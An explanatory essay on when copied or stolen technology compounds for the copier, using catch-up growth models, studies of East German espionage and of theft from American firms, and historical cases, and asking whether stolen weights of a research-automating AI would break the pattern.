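# When copied technology compounds, and whether a stolen AI system that does research would break the pattern

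## What does it mean for copied technology to compound?

Technology transfer is the movement of a technology from its developers to other people who use it. It can happen through purchase, licensing, reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how to make it) or theft. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, trace the practice back to France and Prussia, which imported and reverse engineered British industrial technology in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Japan and South Korea followed between the 1950s and the 1990s, partly through contracts that gave their firms blueprints, staff exchanges and access to foreign manufacturing. All these routes can be called copying, though the original developer helps more in some than in others.

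Suppose a country obtains a jet engine ten years ahead of anything its own firms can make. Its air force is better off at once. If its engineers learn only to build that engine, the country gets a one-time improvement, and when foreign firms bring out a better model, it has to obtain that one too. If working on the engine also teaches them to design its successor sooner, the country keeps benefiting after the copied engine is outdated.

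Copied technology compounds when it raises the copier's own later rate of progress, not just its current level of technology. A copier is dependent when it keeps its position only by copying again. Both terms are relative to the frontier, which is the best technology in use anywhere at a given time.

People can easily miss the difference between a one-time gain and a compounding one when they estimate what copying is worth. In 1985 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that stolen Western technology could cut up to two years from Soviet weapons projects at an advanced stage and up to five years from projects at an earlier one, according to Cheung and colleagues. These are savings per project. If a design bureau saves five years on one weapon but has to steal again for the next, its gain has not compounded. But the agency also thought the savings freed resources for other military research,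 which is one way a single gain might become a lasting one.

### What a copier can take

Copies differ in how much of the original technology they capture. A finished product shows what the technology does and, once dismantled, how its parts fit together. A design adds drawings and specifications. A production process is the machinery, tooling and sequence of steps that turn the design into working units at a tolerable cost. Skilled people can do all this again for something new, which is why China recruited hundreds of Russian defence scientists and engineers after the Soviet collapse.

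*Technology Transfer Issues and a New Technology Transfer Model* (Choi, 2009) describes a similar division, which comes partly from the agricultural economists Vernon Ruttan and Yujiro Hayami. Material transfer moves machines, seeds or tools, and techniques for using them. Design transfer adds blueprints and tooling specifications. Capacity transfer moves the knowledge that lets recipients design and produce new technology on their own. Capacity transfer compounds more or less by definition, but a copied product or blueprint compounds only if the copier can supply what the transfer left out.

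That can take a very long time. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company in China took a licence to build the Spey, a military jet engine from the British firm Rolls-Royce. It acquired advanced lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short training courses. But it then agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from British kits, because it believed its engineers could take a few samples apart and copy them. This baffled Rolls-Royce's advisers, who thought people master an engine by producing it in series. China needed nearly three decades to turn the Spey into an engine of its own, longer than Western and Russian companies take to develop a new generation. Besides the lack of production experience, Cheung and colleagues blame thin funding, weak political backing and the disruption of the Cultural Revolution.

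Types of imitation differ in how much research the copier adds. In duplicative imitation, the copier produces a foreign product with almost no development work. In creative imitation, local engineers fit some of their own components into the foreign platform. Creative adaptation, which Chinese planners call "re-innovation", takes considerably more research, and the result can differ a good deal from the original. A copier that progresses from duplication to adaptation builds a research base while it copies.

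### The catch-up equation

Economists have a compact way of writing down the race between a copier and the frontier:

dA/dt = mA + p(F − A)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the copier's technology improves. The symbols on the right are:

- A, the copier's level of technology;
- F, the level of the frontier, which grows at a rate g;
- m, the rate at which the copier would improve through its own research alone;
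- p, the speed at which the copier absorbs outside knowledge, as a share of the gap per year.

For a whole country, A is usually total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If two countries have the same workforce and machines but one produces a fifth more, the extra fifth is a difference in TFP. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes things that few people would call technology. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) reviews research in which bad policies lower a country's TFP by keeping workers and capital in the wrong firms. For a single firm or a weapons programme, A has to be something narrower, such as the performance of its best engine.

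The term mA works like compound interest, since each year's research builds on the level that earlier research reached. The term p(F − A) represents copying. Each year the copier absorbs a share p of the gap F − A, which is everything the frontier has and the copier lacks. A copier far behind can grow fast on copying alone, but copying adds less as the gap narrows. The idea that latecomers have this advantage goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron in 1962.

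The mathematics began with Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They argued that better-educated American farmers took up new methods earlier because they could follow the technical literature and tell promising ideas from poor ones. So in their model, the share of the gap with the frontier that a country closes each year rises with education. The model has no m, because every improvement comes from the frontier, which advances at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple".

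Later economists added the copier's own research to the model. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) includes an innovation term alongside the catch-up term, and education raises both. *Advanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, 2007), a set of MIT lectures, uses the equation above with different letters.

To see where a copier ends up, write a for the ratio A/F, so that a copier at half the frontier has a = 0.5. Dividing the equation by A gives the copier's growth rate, m + p(1/a − 1). The ratio rises when this exceeds g and falls when it does not. Subtracting g and multiplying by a gives

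da/dt = p − (p + g − m)a

As long as m is below g, the ratio stops changing at

a* = p / (p + g − m)

From then on the copier grows exactly as fast as the frontier and stays a fixed proportion behind it. Acemoglu shows that copiers reach this state from any starting point. Countries with better research or faster absorption end up at a higher level, but in the long run they all grow at the frontier's rate, g.

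A copy can affect several parts of this model. Suppose it raises only A, which is a pure gain in level. The ratio a jumps, but a* does not change, so the copier drifts back towards its old position relative to the frontier. On the way, it grows more slowly than it would have without the copy, because it has less left to absorb.

Suppose the copy raises p, perhaps because the engineers became better at reverse engineering while working on it. Then a* rises, and the copier grows faster until it reaches the new level. It still needs a steady supply of things to copy to stay there. A rise in m also lifts a*, but that gain survives if the supply stops, so it is compounding in the full sense. If m rises above g, the copier no longer settles at a level behind the frontier. It overtakes the frontier and becomes the new one. Acemoglu excludes this case by assuming that m is below g, which is sensible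 for countries that have remained followers for decades.

The equation also suggests a test for dependence. If a copier is cut off from outside knowledge, p falls to zero, and the copier grows at m alone and loses ground at a rate of g − m. A copier with a high p and almost no m can stay close to the frontier for years and look successful until it is cut off. Something close to this happened to China in 1960, when relations with the Soviet Union broke down. The Chinese engine industry had been building Soviet designs under licence. Afterwards, according to Cheung and colleagues, it managed only modest modifications and upgrades, although China's isolation from the West also held it back.

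Rapid growth in a country that copies technology is weak evidence of compounding, because a country with no research of its own will also grow quickly while it is far behind. Their growth rates will differ only when the gap gets small or the supply of technology to copy stops.

A serious objection to the equation is that it probably overstates the growth of copiers that start very far behind. It implies that a wide enough gap lets even a weak copier keep pace with the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel compared it with a version in which absorption weakens when the copier is very far behind, perhaps because technology far ahead of its own is hard to use. In that version, a country keeps falling further behind if p and m together are less than g. Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured this second version. Of the 27 countries that they classed as having too little schooling to keep pace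 with the United States, 22 did fall further behind in TFP, which they found reassuring but did not treat as a formal test. The two versions give nearly the same answer for copiers that absorb quickly.

### Where the five factors fit

Five factors recur in explanations of why some copies compounded and others did not, and each has a place in the equation.

Absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge, sets the value of p. Acemoglu and colleagues say that education, management practices and barriers to adoption raise or lower it. Tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, also affects p. People usually pass it on by working together, so a copier with only documents and samples has to rediscover it. The Rolls-Royce advisers who wanted Xian to build engines in series were making this point.

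The frontier advances at speed g. A higher g lowers a* for any given m and p and makes each copy go out of date sooner.

Compatibility lock-in is the expense and effort of leaving a copied standard once people have built software, parts and training around it. It lowers m because people won't adopt a home-grown design that departs from the standard unless it is worth the expense and effort of switching. Crowding out is the fall in a copier's own research because copying is cheaper or brings greater rewards, and it lowers m more directly.

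A country that lets imitation crowd out its own research is not necessarily making a mistake. Benhabib and Spiegel sketch a country that divides one pool of skilled people between imitation and innovation. The further behind the country is, the greater the return to imitation. In the simplest version, the country is therefore right to put the whole pool into imitation until the gap narrows past a threshold, and then to switch to innovation. It has a problem if it never switches. One explanation that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss is that large established firms may be powerful enough to prevent the change.

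This assignment of factors to symbols is slightly too simple, because some factors affect both m and p. Education raises both in Benhabib and Spiegel's version, and Cheung and colleagues see considerable overlap between the capacity to absorb technology and the capacity to do original research. A copier that cuts its own research to save money may therefore lower p along with m.

### A copy that can do research

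In all of these cases m comes from people. A stolen engine can't design engines, so it helps the copier's research only if engineers learn from it, which is slow and often fails. An AI system that can do research might be an exception.

The AI models behind today's chatbots and coding agents consist largely of long lists of numbers called model weights, which encode what the models can do. Developers set the weights through training, a huge computation on text and other data. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, and a copy of the file works as well as the original. The weights mostly do not reveal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running AI models. Like someone who copies a finished product, whoever copies the weights can use the model straight away but learns little about how to make the next one.

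A research-automating AI is one that does a large part of AI research and development, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Existing systems do some of this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave AI that speeds up AI research as an example of how progress before 2030 could "accelerate dramatically".

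Someone who copied the weights of such a system would get a product that also does the work of a research staff. The copy would raise A, as any copy does. It might also add to m from the day the copier switched it on, before any human engineer understood how it worked. If the system's research then produced a better system, m could keep rising.

The copied system would still need compute, meaning the hardware and time to train models, run them and test ideas. The developer would also still have the stolen weights and could be using them to raise g. Would the m that comes with the copy be large enough, and last long enough, for the thief to overtake that faster frontier, or would the thief soon need the next set of weights?

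## How much has stolen technology helped those who took it?

Most estimates of what espionage is worth are guesses, because thieves seldom keep records that economists can read. East Germany is an exception because its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, logged the scientific and technical material that informants sent back from the West, and by luck the log survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the log to estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

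East Germany made this gain from a low base. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), a working-paper version of the study, puts TFP in West German industry at about 2.9 times the East German level in 1989. By that estimate, East German productivity was about 35 percent of West Germany's, and would have been about 30 percent without the theft.

The estimate also changed between versions of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The 2017 version implies that the ratio would have been only about 6 percent lower without espionage, while another working-paper version implies that the gap would have been 9.5 percent larger. All versions find that espionage helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

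### How the study measured the gain

The log lists 189,725 items received from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while the most productive, a source code-named Froebel at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344. When an item arrived, Stasi evaluators gave it keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy" and passed it to the state firms and research institutes that might use it.

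Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to sort the items into 16 industrial sectors. About 152,000 items belonged to at least one sector, and 100,000 of those concerned office appliances, computers and electronics. They estimated each sector's TFP in East and West Germany from output, employment and investment. The East German figures are later reconstructions, but they are based on confidential internal records, which officials had less reason to falsify than the published statistics.

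East Germany is a convenient place to study technology theft because it had few other ways of getting Western technology. Western governments restricted exports to the communist bloc, and foreign investment and immigration were negligible. So if a sector's productivity jumped after a wave of stolen documents arrived, trade or a foreign partner is unlikely to be the cause.

Let G be the natural logarithm of the ratio of West to East German TFP in a sector. In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is

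G(t+3) − G(t) = ρS + ηP − θG(t) + λ + π + ε

The left-hand side is the change in the gap over three years. On the right are:

- S, the stolen items that the sector received over the previous three years, per million euros of its output;
- P, West Germany's lead in patent applications per million euros of output, which stands in for research spending because no consistent figures exist;
- G(t), the gap at the start of the period;
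- λ and π, which absorb anything peculiar to one sector throughout or common to all sectors in one year;
- ε, whatever is left over.

If stolen information helped East Germany, ρ should be negative, and in the 2017 version it is −0.049. The amount of information had a standard deviation of 1.4 items per million euros of output, and an increase of that size narrowed the log gap by 6.9 percentage points over the next three years. Leaving out the electronics sector, which the Stasi targeted most, made little difference to this result.

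The estimate of θ helps show whether the stolen technology compounded. In the 2017 version it is 0.59, which means that when a sector's gap was narrower than usual, more than half of that improvement had disappeared three years later. A burst of stolen information therefore narrowed the gap only temporarily, and East Germany needed a steady supply to keep it narrower. Short runs of data can make gains seem to fade faster than they do, though Glitz and Meyersson expect this bias to be small. The regression also measures the effects of theft only over the following three years. It would probably miss a rise in m if handling Western designs made East German engineers better researchers over ten or fifteen years.

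### Did the theft cause the gain?

The Stasi chose where to spy, and its choices could distort the result. If it concentrated on sectors that planners expected to catch up anyway, the regression would overstate the benefit of espionage by including progress that would have happened without it. If it concentrated on sectors that were about to fall behind, the regression would understate the benefit. A burst of West German innovation would also hide some of the benefit, because it would widen the gap while giving informants more to steal.

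Glitz and Meyersson addressed this with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause (here, the flow of stolen information) but has no other connection with the outcome. Their first instrument relies on informants already reporting in 1970. Most informants had specific technical training and a career in one company, so the Stasi could not easily move them to another sector when its priorities changed. Glitz and Meyersson used each informant's sector and output in 1970 to predict how much information each sector would receive in later years. They estimated ρ at −0.066 in the 2017 version, using only this predicted part of the flow.

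The second instrument uses the loss of informants who had been sending more than 20 items a year. When one of them retired, lost a job or came close to exposure, a sector lost information for reasons usually unrelated to its prospects. This method gives a ρ of −0.121, which may be too large because West German counter-intelligence could have worked hardest in the sectors that were about to advance. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that it did. Neither instrument's estimate differs from the original −0.049 by more than chance could explain, and Glitz and Meyersson kept the original as the more cautious figure.

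They also ran the same regression on 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's material. If the flow of stolen items merely reflected something about West German industry, such as a slow patch in some sectors, these countries should also have gained on West Germany when the flow rose, but they did not. Only Luxembourg's result came near statistical significance, and it had the opposite sign. The pooled effect for all 18 countries was small and indistinguishable from zero.

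Together, these checks make a good case that the theft raised East German productivity. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimates from the two instruments differ by a factor of nearly two.

### Which items and which sectors mattered

Most of what the informants sent was probably useless. From 1980 the Stasi graded items on a five-point scale, and it rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson conclude that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the economic return. In the 2017 version of their paper, one more very valuable item narrowed the gap about 80 times as much as one more item of unspecified quality. Items graded "valuable" or "average", nine-tenths of the total, had no detectable effect.

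The exact multiple is not very reliable, because the Stasi graded only 40 percent of the items and the results for the rest of the scale are odd. Items of low value also seem to have helped, while a group that evaluators explicitly left ungraded seems to have done harm. But the broad finding is plausible, and it means the number of documents or gigabytes stolen is a poor guide to what the theft was worth.

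Espionage also helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German level. The 2017 version divides the observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. The estimated effect of espionage, ρ, was −0.388 in the group with the smallest gap and −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two. In the group with the largest gap it was −0.032, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The simplest catch-up equation implies the reverse, since a copier that is further behind has more to absorb. The result fits better with the version that Benhabib and Spiegel favoured, in which absorption weakens when the copier is very far behind. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the stronger sectors had the absorptive capacity to use the material. They did not measure that capacity directly, so this is an interpretation of the pattern.

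In electronics, by comparison, East Germany was far behind and the Stasi spied the most. In the 2017 version, West German TFP in the sector was 376 percent higher than East German TFP in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. The gap widened despite some 100,000 items of intelligence, but without them it would have reached an estimated 562 percent. The East German chip programme depended on espionage and never caught up with the fast-moving frontier.

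### The effect on East German research

The 2017 version also finds that sectors which received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen items reduced East German applications over the next three years by about half their average level. West German patenting did not change. The stolen information seems to have crowded out East German research, and the Stasi itself claimed that espionage had saved the economy an estimated 75 million East German marks in research spending.

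Patents are an imperfect measure of research, especially when the work is copying. A team that spends two years getting a stolen design to work in an East German factory may do a lot of engineering and have nothing new to patent. Some of the fall in patenting may therefore reflect a change in the kind of work rather than the amount. However, Glitz and Meyersson note that in the few years for which East Germany also recorded the number of inventors and patent engineers, those numbers moved closely with patent applications.

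Glitz and Meyersson simulated East German productivity without espionage in two ways. If East German research had stayed as it was, the log productivity gap with West Germany would have been about 0.083 wider in 1989. If research had recovered once there was nothing to steal, the gap would have been 0.061 wider. The crowding out of East Germany's own research thus cancelled roughly a quarter of the benefit of espionage. That share is very uncertain, because it depends on how much East German patents raised productivity, and the estimate of that effect is not clearly different from zero.

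Even so, espionage was cheap compared with its estimated benefit. The 2017 version values the extra output at about 4.6 billion euros in 1988, or 6 percent of what the 16 sectors produced. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put the branch's operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. Operating budgets leave out many costs, but those costs would have to be very large to make the espionage a bad investment.

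The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, nevertheless judged the programme a failure. She argued that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East German innovation suffered as money went into stealing. Glitz and Meyersson agree that research suffered but call the programme a success based on their productivity figures. These views can be reconciled because, in the terms used here, East Germany both gained and became more dependent. The theft raised the level of its technology while it lasted, but there is no sign that it raised the country's own rate of progress.

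Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether reliance on espionage contributed to the poor performance of East German firms after unification in 1990. Unification cut off the supply of stolen technology, but the firms also lost their planned economy and their protection from Western competitors within a few months, so it would be hard to separate the causes. The planned economy and the embargo against East Germany also make it risky to apply the size of espionage's effects there to a market economy today.

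### What American victims lost

Most of the available evidence on more recent theft comes from the victims. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly disclosed attempts to steal proprietary information from American firms, drawn from court filings, government announcements, news reports and earlier lists of cases. Of these, 126 succeeded. China was the suspected beneficiary in 129 of the 164, and semiconductor companies were the most frequent targets.

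The study compared each victim with untargeted firms in the same industry, before and after the theft began. Within five years, the victims' revenue was about 40 percent below the level expected from that comparison, and it had not recovered after eight. Spending on research and development (R&D) eventually fell by a similar amount, though more gradually and less consistently.

Kao and Tadepalli used the 38 failed attempts to test whether thieves pick firms that are about to decline. In one, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job at a Japanese competitor's Shanghai office, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. The targets of failed attempts were also firms worth stealing from, yet their revenue did not fall noticeably. Averaged over all the years after the attempt, revenue was about 24 percent lower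 where the theft succeeded and 5 percent lower where it failed, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

On average, R&D was about 16 percent lower after a successful theft and unchanged after a failed one, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out equal effects. So there is good evidence that theft reduces victims' revenue, and weaker evidence that it reduces their research. Poor management could also explain the declines, since firms with lax security may be badly run in other ways too. Kao and Tadepalli found no significant differences before the thefts between firms where the theft succeeded and firms where it failed. This makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

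The study could cover only thefts that someone discovered and disclosed. In more than half of the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed firms in its line of business, and typically more than two years passed between the start of the espionage and its announcement. Undetected thefts may have done less damage, or may have escaped notice because the thief was more skilful.

The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on R&D. Kao and Tadepalli's preferred explanation is that in fast-moving industries a stolen technology soon becomes obsolete anyway, so the victim loses less. If so, the thief also gains less there, unless it can keep improving what it took. But they add that firms in low-R&D industries may simply be worse at making up for the loss with new inventions, or may have thinner margins.

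### Why the victim's loss need not be the thief's gain

Kao and Tadepalli could not measure firm by firm whether Chinese companies gained what American companies lost, because only 27 of their cases involved a listed company that received the technology. They looked at exports instead. Ten years after the first theft in a sector, American exports were 40 percent lower. Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain, and world exports in the same sectors fell by 10 percent.

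These figures are less reliable than those for individual firms. Only a few months earlier, in a December 2025 draft, Kao and Tadepalli had put the fall in American exports at 60 percent. The test with failed attempts also gives a strange result for China, whose exports rose in sectors where the theft had failed. Taken literally, this means that successful theft left Chinese exporters worse off than failed theft did. More likely, the export figures reflect something else about these sectors. A third of the product categories in the failed group also appear in the successful one, which further weakens the comparison.

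China may also have gained in ways that don't show up in export figures. A Chinese firm with stolen technology can make goods for the home market that China used to import. Consistent with this, the victims' sales to China were about 60 percent lower after five years. But their sales within the United States fell by just as much, which Chinese production for Chinese customers can't explain.

The East German case is nearly the opposite. East Germany gained, and the 2017 version found no effect on West German productivity growth. West German firms could still use everything the Stasi had copied, and they didn't lose customers because they hardly competed with East German firms. American and Chinese firms, however, sell in many of the same markets, so a technology earns its owner less once a rival has a copy.

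A victim can lose business even when no technology changes hands. A manager at a Chinese plant owned by the American sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave a local competitor details of Orbit's pricing strategy, which the competitor used to undercut it. Orbit lost sales, but the competitor learned nothing about how to make a better sprinkler. When thieves compete on price, customers get part of the benefit. Lower prices would also reduce the value of world exports, which might account for some of the 10 percent fall, though Kao and Tadepalli did not test this.

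Theft could still improve the thief's relative position without improving its technology. If victims respond by cutting their research, the frontier's growth rate g drops, and a copier whose own technology isn't improving falls behind more slowly. The evidence for this is thin. The fall in victims' R&D is the less certain part of the firm-level results and appears only in industries with many competitors. Other firms in the targeted industries did not cut their R&D, and were about 5 percent more likely to file a patent after the theft, perhaps because they were trying to stay ahead of whoever now had the technology.

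## Why do some copiers learn from what they copy?

East German industries that were already close to the Western level gained more from stolen information than those far behind. One explanation is that engineers in the more advanced industries had more absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use knowledge from outside. The term comes from *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989), which argued that firms do research partly so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Until then, economists had usually treated a firm's research as a way of producing inventions.

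*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) bases the argument on psychological research into memory, which found that people learn new things by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment, students who knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. But the psychologist Harry Harlow found that learners who stop practising one type of problem before they master it learn little that helps with the next type. The Chinese engineers who planned to learn the Spey by assembling ten engines may have had this problem.

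A firm also needs more than a few well-informed individuals. An expert who follows foreign research is of little use if colleagues can't understand the expert's explanations. But if everyone has the same training, they may miss or reject ideas from outside. Firms can hire people with the right background, but Cohen and Levinthal thought this had limits. Much of what a researcher needs to know concerns the firm's own products, routines and problems, and new technical staff take a long time to learn it.

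### Why absorption builds on itself

If people learn by adding to what they know, absorptive capacity is cumulative. A firm that understands this year's technology needs less effort to understand next year's. It can also better judge which new developments are worth pursuing, so it is more likely to keep investing.

The same process can work in reverse when a firm stops doing research in a fast-moving field. The firm no longer recognises the early signs of an important advance, so it sees no reason to start again. If it notices later, it has more to catch up on and may reasonably decide that doing so would cost too much. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". One of their examples is Monsanto, an American company that stopped making a type of silicon used in electronics. The economist Robert Reich feared that Monsanto could never return, because each generation of the technology built on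 the last.

In the catch-up equation, p therefore depends on the copier's past research. A copier that stops its own research loses m at once but may lose p only gradually, as its knowledge goes out of date.

### Evidence that research has two roles

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe absorptive capacity directly, so they looked for its effect on research budgets. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more when there is a lot to learn and learning it is hard. They tested this with mid-1970s data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers and a survey in which research managers rated how relevant eleven sciences were to their industry. They assumed that firms find basic sciences such as physics harder to learn from than applied sciences such as metallurgy, because basic researchers pay less attention to what firms need.

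In one set of estimates, an extra point of relevance for a basic science, on a seven-point scale, went with R&D spending that was higher by 0.19 percent of sales. For an applied science, it went with spending that was lower by 0.08 percent of sales. Computer science is an applied science, but its effect was similar to that of some basic ones. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that it was advancing so quickly that it was hard to keep up with, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. More importantly, the study shows that firms set their budgets as if research helped them learn, but not that the firms that spent more learned more.

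Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, looked at productivity instead. They studied industries in twelve countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In simplified notation, their equation is

growth of A = αR + δG + βRG

Here R is R&D spending as a share of output, and G is the logarithm of the gap between the industry's TFP and that of the leading country. The coefficient α measures how much research raises productivity through innovation, δ measures how much an industry catches up without research, and β measures how much research speeds up the catching up. They found that research mattered for both innovation and catching up. Education also had a large effect on productivity growth, while trade had only a small one.

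The total return to research in this equation is α + βG, so the return is higher in industries that are further behind. An industry at the frontier gets only α, because it has no leader to learn from. Studies of American industry alone may therefore understate the return to research in other countries.

This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Lehto, Böckerman and Huovari (2011) found that an individual plant's own research raised its productivity less the further the plant was from its industry's frontier. A plant that lags behind others in its industry may have problems, such as poor management, that also make its research less useful. A national industry that lags behind the American one could still contain many well-run plants.

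Griffith and colleagues found that research helped most far from the frontier, whereas East German espionage helped most near it. Both results can be true because doing research trains engineers and espionage supplies blueprints. A weak industry may gain more from training its engineers than from another stolen blueprint, while an industry that already has good engineers may be short of blueprints.

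The two studies also cover different kinds of laggards. The industries that Griffith and colleagues studied were in market economies with well-educated workforces. In such industries, research might bring larger gains as the gap widens, even if an industry as far behind as East German electronics could make little use of extra information. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

### A threshold for catching up

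Aghion and Jaravel argue in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that absorptive capacity affects whether countries converge or diverge. Benhabib and Spiegel's favoured model shows how countries could diverge.

In the simplest catch-up equation, copying adds p(1/a − 1) to a copier's growth rate, which has no upper limit as a, the ratio of its technology to the frontier, approaches zero. In Benhabib and Spiegel's preferred version, the copier's growth rate is instead

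growth of A = m + p(1 − a)

Copying can now add no more than p, which is why a copier keeps falling behind if m + p is less than g. If m + p is more than g, and m is less than g, the copier settles at

a* = 1 − (g − m)/p

Suppose the frontier grows by 2 percent a year and a country would grow by 0.5 percent through its own research. If p is 1 percent and the country starts at a fifth of the frontier, it grows at first by 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3 percent a year. As it falls further behind, its growth rises towards 1.5 percent but can't exceed it, so the country never grows fast enough to keep up.

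If p is 3 percent instead, the same country starts growing at 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.9 percent. It catches up until it reaches half the frontier's level, where its growth has slowed to 2 percent. The table compares the long-run outcomes of the two versions.

| Speed of absorption, p | Long-run level in the simplest version | Long-run level in the version with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 40% of the frontier | Falls towards zero |
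| 3% a year | 67% | 50% |
| 15% a year | 91% | 90% |

One reason for such a limit is that the newest technology may not suit a country that is far behind. A machine designed for a factory with plentiful capital and skilled workers may be of little use where both are scarce.

Benhabib and Spiegel assumed that both m and p depend on education, so they could express the threshold in years of schooling. They estimated that in 1960 a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling for it to keep pace with the United States. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had become better educated. But schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it, compared with 27 countries in 1960.

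Of those 27 countries, 22 did fall behind, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from growth between 1960 and 1995 and then checked it against growth in the same period, so some agreement was likely. Xu (2000) provides better evidence in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, a study of technology transfers by American multinationals in 40 countries. The transfers raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones, and Xu also found that a country needed a minimum level of education to benefit.

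### British machines and migrants in early American textiles

In the late eighteenth century Britain led the world in cotton spinning, and it banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Americans got some of the designs anyway. By 1789 Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought spinning machines that local craftsmen had built on a British pattern, but no one could get them to work well enough to be useful.

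That year Samuel Slater emigrated from England, where he had learned to run a cotton mill as an apprentice. Brown hired him, and Slater rebuilt the machinery with local woodworkers and metalworkers. The mill was spinning cotton by the end of 1790. Brown already had a copy of the technology, but he needed someone who had experience using it, and Slater needed craftsmen who could make the parts.

A second wave of copying relied more on American skills. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell visited British mills between 1810 and 1812 and studied their power looms. Back in Massachusetts, he and the mechanic Paul Moody developed their own working loom, and their company put spinning and weaving in the same factory. David Jeremy's *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution* (1981) traces how immigrant workers brought British methods to America and American mechanics then adapted them.

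American mechanics also invented new methods. In 1828 John Thorp of Rhode Island patented a form of ring spinning, a continuous method that mills around the world eventually adopted. The copied technology had compounded by helping to create an industry that could improve on the best existing methods. Skills were one cause, but trade embargoes, the War of 1812 and later tariffs also gave American mills time to learn by protecting them from British competition.

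### Translating the Industrial Revolution into Japanese

Japan had to learn from much further away. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. There were also few in Japanese, which made foreign technology hard to learn.

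Japan's first cotton spinning mill is an example. A lord, Shimazu Nariakira, had an English book on spinning and wanted his adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, to use it. Ishikawa couldn't read English, so Shimazu had the book translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Shimazu hired Ishikawa.

Translators couldn't easily put such books into Japanese because the language had no words for many of the things in them. In the 1850s the government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to work on English-Japanese dictionaries. Translators made new words out of Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". With shared dictionaries, different translators were more likely to use the same word for the same thing.

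After the Meiji Restoration brought a modernising government to power in 1868, the Japanese state paid for much of the translation of technical books. Private publishers had little reason to do so, because rivals could paraphrase their work. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 percent of the technical translators they could identify from 1870 to 1885 worked for the government. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

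The government also made sure that people could use the books. It made elementary school compulsory in 1872, and between 1874 and 1890 attendance rose from 40 to 91 percent among boys and from 15 to 72 percent among girls. Officials knew that some know-how could not be written down, so they also hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers and sent Japanese students abroad.

Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60 percent by the late 1890s. To test whether technical knowledge caused the change, Juhász and colleagues measured how relevant British technology was to each industry. They compared the wording of English technical manuals for each industry with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile yarn scored highest, while spices and lead were near the bottom. The scores didn't depend on which books the Japanese translated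 or which of their industries succeeded.

Between 1880 and 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries whose score was one standard deviation higher. Productivity, which Juhász and colleagues inferred from trade data, grew 1.2 points a year faster. The effect on exports is large, but the scores explain only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth across the 71 industries.

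The timing also fits. Between 1875 and 1880, Japanese exports grew more slowly in the industries where British technology was most relevant. This pattern reversed around 1890, soon after the surge in technical books, and by 1895 exports from those industries were clearly growing faster than others. Other countries had no such reversal on average, and their exports from the most relevant industries grew more slowly over the whole period. In countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages, export growth had almost no relationship to the relevance of British technology, which was still better than elsewhere.

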